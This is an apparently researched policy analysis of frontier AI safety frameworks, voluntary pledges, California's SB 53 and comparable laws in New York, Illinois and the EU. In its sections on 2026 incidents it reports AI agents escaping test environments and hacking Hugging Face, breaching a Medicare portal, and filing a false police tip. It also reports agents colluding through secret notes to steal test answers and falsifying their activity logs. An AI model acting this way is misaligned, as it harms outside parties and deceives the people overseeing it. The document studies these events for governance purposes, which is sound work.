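In May 2024, 20 companies made more demanding promises at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework.

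Whether a company had published a framework was easy to verify, so those eight failures are clearer than any of the White House scores. The quality of the twelve published frameworks is harder to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

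Those industries have had decades to develop their methods, so AI companies' low scores against their standards are partly to be expected. Comparing each company's commitments with what other AI companies already promise is fairer. A developer that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where companies could adopt practices that banks and nuclear operators already use, but seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

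In Stelling and colleagues' assessment of companies' written safety frameworks, every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could check. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Such promises are hard to break, because if a company promises only to consider a pause, nobody can show that it should have paused. The scores cover only the documents, so a company with a vague framework might still be careful in practice.

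### The newest safety grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on what they do as well as what they promise. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, the institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against absolute standards, and the institute averaged their grades.

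| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

The reviewers gave the lowest marks for existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity as a whole. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had received some of the worst possible grades in that area in the winter edition. In the summer all three failed it, and no company scored above D+. The reviewers also found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had used a model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it.

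The Future of Life Institute's grades depend partly on its own priorities. One indicator is whether a company's leaders endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The institute also cannot verify what companies report about themselves. So the exact grades deserve less weight than the policy changes the index records, which anyone can check by comparing versions of the documents. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that governments had not yet put a lasting alternative in place.

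### How companies loosened their frameworks

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

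Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company cannot commit to the second list alone. The reason it gives is a "collective action problem". If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor or strong evidence that all its close competitors have dangerous models under control.

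This reasoning is plausible, and Anthropic published it in full. The company also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected competitive pressure, before anyone could learn whether it would have kept its word. The chief executive and one other officer usually make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

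Anthropic tightened other parts of the policy. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in April 2026 it gave the trust the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers.

Google DeepMind and xAI explained their changes less fully. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of each company's framework. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a model that substantially sped up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, but later removed both the number and the dates. It also allowed itself to justify releasing a model by comparing the model's added risk with that of competitors' models. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August, it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and wrote only that it "may notify" the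 authorities.

Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Under clauses like this, when one developer lowers its safeguards, others can cite that as grounds for lowering theirs without breaking their own frameworks.

### The pauses and incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Several experts thought the models might already have reached a level at which OpenAI's own policy required a temporary pause (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*).

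OpenAI did then pause some of its work. On 7 August it decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later explained that the company paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

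These pauses are the best evidence for self-regulation. They delayed valuable work during intense competition, and OpenAI had promised in its framework to pause at the threshold Astra may have reached. But the company alone decided what to stop and when to resume. It also began rewriting the framework as its models approached the limits in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its rivals did not have to pause. Anthropic said that month that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

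Both companies also published embarrassing information about themselves. Fortune's October 2026 article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that by 16 October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases, most from May or June, in which its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) misbehaved. One company's disclosures can prompt others to investigate. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests.

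The victims often learned of these incidents late. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

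In July one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage. But they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, an account of this and other unintended actions, and suspended live internet access for its internal tests.

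Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents remain unpublished, so they cannot compare companies by the number of disclosures. OpenAI's 19 cases might reflect poor control of its agents, a thorough search for problems, or both. A company that searched less and published nothing would look safer. Requiring every developer to report incidents would partly correct this.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

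If no company wants to slow down alone, the natural remedy is for the leading developers to slow down together. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. The four want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

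The plaintiffs have to prove that an agreement existed. Executives can respond warmly to one another's essays without committing their companies to anything. If there was an agreement, it might be illegal even if the companies had good intentions. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Courts do accept many technical safety standards that competitors write together, so an agreement on test methods would be easier to defend than one on the pace of development.

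The suit leaves companies two lawful ways to slow down. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. But the largest developers have already weakened their promises to pause alone, and several now say they would pause only if their competitors did too. An agreement among competitors to pause together is the kind most likely to attract an antitrust claim.

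Amodei had anticipated the difficulty and, Huamani reports, asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to make them possible. A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than a private agreement.

### The chemical industry's experience

Other industries promised safety under threat of regulation before AI companies did. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes of practice on health, safety and the environment.

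King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members with chemical companies outside the programme, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database to which American factories must report their releases of listed chemicals. They weighted the releases by toxicity and allowed for each factory's size and type. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some estimates suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is "difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions".

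*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three reasons why self-regulation programmes fail. Companies with poor records may join to improve their image (adverse selection). Members may do less than they promised because nobody can see the difference (moral hazard). Companies outside the programme benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding). The eight companies that signed in Seoul but published no framework got the good publicity without doing the work, much as one would expect from moral hazard.

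The chemical industry later strengthened its programme. By 2002 it had replaced the original codes and introduced mandatory security rules with outside verification, according to an industry representative quoted in the Duke Chronicle (2002). King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. He thinks effective programmes tend to rely on outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation, and on impartial compliance checks.

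Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so they may find it easier to watch one another than hundreds of chemical companies did. But King and Lenox could measure the programme's results only because a law forced factories to publish their emissions. AI has no comparable measure of how much danger each company creates, so an AI version of Responsible Care could fail for years before anyone proved it.

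### What enforcement can and cannot add

A binding rule can apply to all competitors in a jurisdiction at once, so a careful company need not worry that domestic rivals will skip the same precautions. It can also give officials access to information that a company would prefer to keep private, and set a deadline for reporting incidents. Some developers want such rules. OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on what a model can do.

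Whether companies' safety commitments are enough depends largely on which ones the law enforces. California now penalises large developers that break their own published frameworks, but companies can write a separate document to comply with the law. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law. It kept its Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that the law does not require. Anthropic also addresses California's legal definitions in separate compliance documents. If courts look only at the legal document, a company could abandon its more ambitious promises without a penalty.

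A penalty also cannot create a reliable safety test. If scientists do not know how to measure a dangerous tendency in a model, a court can establish that the company ran the required tests, but not that the model is safe. The law's reach is limited too. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, but this does not guarantee that a foreign government will hear about an intrusion into its own systems.

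Reporting deadlines work only for incidents that a company has noticed. With the false police tip, part of the two-month delay came before Anthropic knew what its model had done. To shorten that part, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents, and the regulator would need enough technical skill to judge the quality of that monitoring.

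## How much of the advice reached the statute: California, 2024 to 2026

SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, lets California penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill exactly a year earlier, and in between he took advice from a panel of academics. The vetoed bill, the panel's report and the statute deal with much the same companies and risks. Comparing them shows what lawmakers took from the panel, what they left out, and what they had wanted before the panel gave its advice.

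### From the first bill to the second

The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer would have had to put cybersecurity safeguards and a full shutdown mechanism in place before training began. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and it could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk. Companies that run large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

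Mission Local reports that eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical". In his veto message, however, Newsom rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and accepted that a California-only law might be warranted if it was based on evidence.

He then asked three people to prepare a report: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They published a draft on 18 March 2025. Two dozen outside experts reviewed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about many things. The panel also invited wider comment before publishing the final version on 17 June. Bommasani and colleagues covered only frontier models and left out AI's effects on jobs and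 the environmental impact of data centres.

Senator Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced a new bill, SB 53, before the panel reported. The first version protected whistleblowers and provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0. On 9 July, 22 days after the panel's final report, Wiener announced that he was expanding the bill into a transparency law for the largest developers. He credited the panel's recommendations for the new provisions in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

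The bill grew again a week later. In its analysis of 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed annual third-party audits, which it said would implement the panel's advice on outside assessment. Amendments on 5 September cut the bill back. According to the California Legislature, the Assembly approved the amended bill on 12 September by 45 votes to 7. The Senate, which had passed the earlier, smaller bill without opposition, approved the final version with eight votes against. Newsom signed it 104 days after the panel reported.

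### The bill, the advice and the law compared

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Panel's report (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duties | Safeguards and a shutdown capability before training; no release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Principles only; consider risks early in design | Write and follow a framework, with standards the developer chooses |
| Transparency | Redacted safety records for the public; full copies for the Attorney General on request | Companies should publish information on safety practices, testing and effects | Published framework; a report with each new model; confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
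| Third-party assessment | Annual compliance audit | Outside evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | Disclose how far outsiders took part; no audit |
| Whistleblowers | Employees may report breaches to the Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Consider protecting good-faith reports of risks even where no law is broken | Protects employees whose work concerns the risk of critical incidents |
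| Incident reporting | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users | To the state emergency office within 15 days; the public may also report |
| Thresholds | 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | Fit the threshold to the purpose; avoid generic tests of company size | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Who may update definitions | Board of Frontier Models, by regulation | Lawmakers should provide a way to change both the numbers and the measures | The legislature, after recommendations from the Department of Technology |
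| Penalties | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for a repeat offence | No amounts | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 follows the panel most closely on transparency and incident reporting. The panel wanted compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, and the law provides for both. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but does not have to review those from the public.

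Lawmakers took only part of the panel's advice on thresholds. The panel had warned against thresholds based on company size and worried that they could catch huge companies that were only trying out AI. SB 53 spares such companies if they train no frontier model. But it still exempts a small developer from the heavier duties because of its size, even if its model passes 10^26 operations. The developer must report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it does not have to publish a framework or its assessments of catastrophic risk.

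The power to update the definitions shrank in stages. SB 1047 would have given it to the Board of Frontier Models, a body inside the Government Operations Agency that would also have set auditing standards. In the July version of SB 53, the Attorney General could redefine a "large developer" by regulation. The final law gives the Department of Technology only an advisory role. The department consults academics, companies, open-source developers and other governments, then sends the legislature recommendations every year from 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that any update needs the legislature's approval. The committee's staff had noted that the 10^26 figure will probably need revision, because a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less computation as training becomes more efficient.

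The penalties are hard to compare because SB 53's are much smaller than SB 1047's but do not require anyone to have been harmed. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model at the bill's minimum cost of $100 million could have faced a penalty of about $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat offence, if computing made up nearly all of that cost. The developer would have owed this only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a penalty for a missing report or a broken promise.

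### What the late amendments removed

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the September cuts to "opposition concerns". Jason Winshell, a journalist at the San Francisco Public Press, wrote in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

The audit requirement was the largest part of the advice to be dropped. Under the July proposal, an outside auditor would have checked every year, starting in 2030, whether a developer was following its own safety protocol. The committee chose the late start to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The audit was already a modest version of what the panel had in mind because, like the later Illinois audit, it would have checked compliance without testing the model. Even so, it was the only part of the bill that would have sent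 an outsider into every large developer. Under the final law, a company that hardly uses outside assessors only has to disclose that.

The final law removed a fairly narrow power of the Attorney General to adjust the law's scope. He could have updated the definition for well-resourced companies at the frontier. If he had concluded that a smaller developer, or one well behind the frontier, also posed a substantial catastrophic risk, he would have had to send the legislature a proposal and wait for a new statute.

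Contractors lost their whistleblower protection under the bill, including, as Assembly committee staff noted, outside red-teamers and auditors. The panel had recommended a "safe harbor" to shield outside evaluators from legal trouble. Even among employees, the final law's special protection covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovers a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also blames the late amendments for the narrower eligibility.

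Besides the tenfold cut in the maximum penalty, several smaller changes favored developers. The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million. Developers had to send the emergency office confidential summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, instead of publishing the assessments. A false statement about risk became lawful if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Cities and counties lost the power to regulate frontier models.

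The July bill defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final law made this stricter by lowering the threshold for deaths or serious injuries to 50, but it counts only harm from a single incident, while the July bill also counted harm from a connected series of acts.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* calls the narrower law a better first step than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047, because it leaves room for experiments while giving the state information about new risks. Anthropic likewise preferred disclosure to what it called the prescriptive technical mandates of the earlier bill. This is a reasonable argument for dropping the shutdown requirement, which would have written a technical solution into law, but a weaker one for dropping the audits, because audits also produce information.

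### What a large developer has to do

Take an imaginary company that earned $800 million last year and is training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It passes both thresholds, so it is a large frontier developer. Its year under SB 53 might go as follows:

1. **January.** The company publishes its frontier AI framework. This has to explain, among other things, which abilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. It has to review the framework at least once a year.
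2. **March.** Its own engineers have started to use the model. The company sends the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, and repeats this every three months unless it has notified the office of another reasonable schedule.
3. **1 June.** The company releases the model. By that day it must publish a transparency report with the model's intended uses and restrictions, a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part.
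4. **10 June.** The company discovers that it lost control of the model and that someone was injured as a result. It has until 25 June to report this to the emergency office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.
5. **1 September.** The company relaxes one of its safety thresholds. By 1 October it must publish the new framework and justify the change.

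The company must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally and update them monthly on its response. It may redact trade secrets and security details from its published documents, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

The state never approves the model, and nobody can refuse permission for the June release if the company has published the right documents and followed its framework. The September change is also lawful, even if the company makes it because a rival has just lowered its standards. Once in force, SB 53 would have required the companies that weakened their frameworks in 2025 and early 2026 to give reasons, but not to keep their old promises.

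If the same company earned $400 million, it would only have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, but it would still have to report incidents within the same deadlines.

### The first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. SB 53 did not allow the watchdog to take the dispute to court.

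The incident reporting rules faced a harder test in July, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, which drew on an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a message board where agents left each other secret notes. About 700 joined the attack to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, and some of them faked parts of their activity logs.

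On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at the emergency office, told an Assembly hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of these incidents triggered the law.

The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. It has four parts:

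- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

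Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, which rules out the first and third parts, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe, which rules out the second. The fourth may apply, because the agents falsified their logs and the test seems to have been designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But it is debatable whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI found it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered mandatory disclosure in California, New York or Illinois.

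The July 2025 version of SB 53 counted any loss of control that damaged property or cost somebody money as a reportable incident, and it counted deception whether or not it raised the risk of catastrophe. Under that version, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack if it caused Hugging Face a financial loss. The state lost that report when the September amendments limited several kinds of incident to those that actually harmed people.

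With a lower threshold, a small office could receive more reports than it can read. The office's spokesperson told Mission Local that lawmakers did not intend to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That makes sense for a stolen laptop or a leaked password, but much less for hundreds of AI agents attacking another company, which is close to the loss of control that lawmakers had in mind.

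The audits might also have helped. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate what had happened, but on its own terms. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. An auditor with a statutory duty could have investigated those questions. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that had proposed the audits, said it was unclear whether "anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

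Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Both claims are plausible but hard to check, since no official ever had to apply SB 1047's definitions to a real case. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed the bill, said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna still thinks the federal government should regulate AI. OpenAI, which had also opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a change that would bind its rivals as well.

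California did act against OpenAI, but under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and ignored signs that its agents had escaped. He also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial.

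The suit gives some support to those who argued that general laws could deal with harm from AI. Bonta seeks court orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models, which would go further than a $1 million fine. But he had to start from an attack that had already happened, and he complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public blog posts and redacted documents. A broader reporting duty would have given the state some of this information earlier, along with information about other developers.

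The Carnegie Endowment's study of November 2026 gives a more favourable account of the first year. Ziosi treats SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, the state checks their claims, and lawmakers use the results to write better rules later. According to the study, California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, sufficient reporting from companies on serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research. Basic choices also remain open, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

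The study's lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the panel's report, and Cuéllar, who co-led the panel, worked on both. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and another of the study's writers now works for the emergency office. They know the subject well, but they are partly assessing their own idea, so the gaps they concede are stronger evidence than their praise. There is also little public data to judge by. The emergency office and the Attorney General must publish annual summaries of incident and whistleblower reports, but the first are not due until January 2027.

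### New York and Illinois

Only a few of the many state AI bills addressed catastrophic risk, and California's SB 53 was the first of those to become law (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. All three states rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

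New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, days before the California panel published its final report. That version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53, and the maximum for a first violation is now $1 million. From 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days.

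Illinois enacted the audits that California dropped. They begin in 2028, two years later than SB 1047 would have required and two years earlier than the July version of SB 53. This makes it harder to argue that no legislature could have passed such a requirement. No developer has yet had to undergo an audit, so it is not yet known whether the audits are practical. Illinois also gave the auditing industry less time to prepare than the California committee thought it needed.

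### What difference the panel made

Demand for a law arose independently of the panel. California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, before the panel existed, and New York's legislature passed its own bill without waiting for the panel's final advice. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but wrote in his veto message that safety protocols "must be adopted". If he had signed it, California would have had binding rules a year earlier, with audits from 2026.

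There is better evidence that the panel changed the contents of SB 53. Before June 2025 the bill dealt with whistleblowers and public computing. Within a month of the final report it had gained safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting, and the Assembly committee had proposed audits. Legislators and their staff cited the panel for these additions at the time. The committee also named two features that the panel had recommended and the RAISE Act lacked: a transparency report for each released model and a reporting channel inside each company.

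Still, Wiener could have taken most of this from his own earlier bill, SB 1047, which already contained safety protocols, published records, audits and protection for whistleblowers. He also had a political reason to credit the panel, because a governor who has asked for expert advice will find it awkward to veto a bill that follows it. This is close to Boswell's substantiating use of expertise, except that somebody else had chosen the experts. The panel probably had more influence on SB 53's emphasis, since both gave transparency priority over direct limits on what developers could build.

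The panel most likely made it easier for Newsom to sign a law that was already much milder than the one he had rejected. He vetoed one bill, received the panel's report, and signed the next, which suggests that the panel made his signature possible. But other things also changed that year. The second bill had no shutdown requirement, no board and no power to block a release, and Anthropic supported it. Models had become more capable, and the panel itself recorded stronger evidence of danger. Any of these might have been enough for Newsom, who had never opposed regulation in principle.

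New York's legislature acted without a panel of this kind, and the state still ended up with a similar law. The comparison is rough, because by the time Hochul signed, she could use SB 53, which had drawn on California's panel, as a model. It still suggests that governors and companies can push a bill towards disclosure and lower penalties whether or not experts have reported.

The removal of the audits shows the limits of the panel's influence most clearly. Lawmakers dropped them even though outside evaluation was one of the panel's central recommendations, the Assembly committee had cited the panel when it proposed them, and they would not have started for more than four years. Lawmakers kept the duties that large developers mostly met already, such as publishing a framework, but not the one that would have allowed outside checks. People who suspect industry influence would have predicted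 this, although the shortage of qualified auditors also gave lawmakers a defensible reason.

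## From expert guidelines to the European Union's AI Act

California's panel reported after lawmakers had passed a bill and the governor had vetoed it. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, instead appointed its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018, almost three years before it proposed the AI Act and six years before the Act became law. The EU case also helps test the suspicion that industry members weaken a panel's advice, because one of the experts accused his colleagues of this in 2019, before anyone knew what the law would contain.

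### The group and its documents

Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group's work, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission gave the group two main tasks. It had to write ethics guidelines for the people who build and use AI, and policy and investment recommendations for EU institutions and national governments. EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists a further task, helping the Commission prepare legislative proposals. In a footnote to its call for members, the Commission wrote that the group's documents "will not bind the Commission to any specific follow up".

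The Commission had planned for up to 30 members but chose 52. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019), a member, counted 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. *No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with members, also counts lobbying associations as industry, which brings the industry total to 26, half the group. By the article's count, the software company SAP was represented three times, by its own AI expert, a trade association and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had only four ethicists and no academic expert on data protection.

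The group published a draft of its guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and released the final version on 8 April 2019. It derived seven concrete requirements, including human oversight and transparency, from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability). For each requirement it wrote questions that a developer could work through, but a company faced no legal consequences for ignoring the guidelines.

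In June 2019 the group followed with 33 policy recommendations. IIEA's *An EU Approach to AI* notes that the experts warned against "prescriptive regulation", which they thought could hold back innovation. But they also asked for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, and ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* lists a risk-based approach to new AI regulation among their proposals. The campaign group Access Now, whose staff sat on the panel, applauded the call for a ban, but its *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* complained that the overriding aim was to get AI into use as quickly as possible.

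The last of the main documents, the final assessment list, came out in July 2020, after organisations had tested the questions in a pilot. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describes it as a self-assessment checklist, so developers judge their own answers.

### From seven requirements to articles of law

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a consultation document that set out options for a law. It proposed mandatory requirements only for high-risk AI, covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, with special rules for identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. The Commission reasoned that existing laws already reflected some of the group's seven requirements, but that in many industries those laws did not specifically cover transparency, traceability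 or human oversight.

Some members of the group were unhappy with the result. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh complained that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. According to a summary by Peschl, they liked the emphasis on trustworthiness but found ethics almost absent.

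The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It said in the explanatory memorandum that it had derived the minimum requirements for high-risk systems from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had piloted. This statement is the most direct evidence that the guidelines influenced the law, although the Commission had a reason to present its proposal as tried and tested. The final Act of 2024 kept most of these requirements.

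| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Main binding provisions in the AI Act | What the Act leaves voluntary or to other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to monitor, override and stop a high-risk system (Article 14) | Oversight of lower-risk systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (Article 9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | The same measures for lower-risk systems |
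| Privacy and data governance | Standards for training and test data (Article 10) | Privacy, which EU data protection law already covers |
| Transparency | Instructions for organisations that use a high-risk system (Article 13); disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes (Article 50); explanations of certain decisions (Article 86) | Explanations of most other AI decisions |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data (Article 10); assessments of the effect on fundamental rights by some users (Article 27) | Diverse design teams; consulting the people affected |
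| Societal and environmental well-being | Developers of general-purpose models must document energy use | Nearly everything else |
| Accountability | Quality management (Article 17); a conformity check before sale (Article 43); reports of serious incidents (Article 73) | Compensation for victims |

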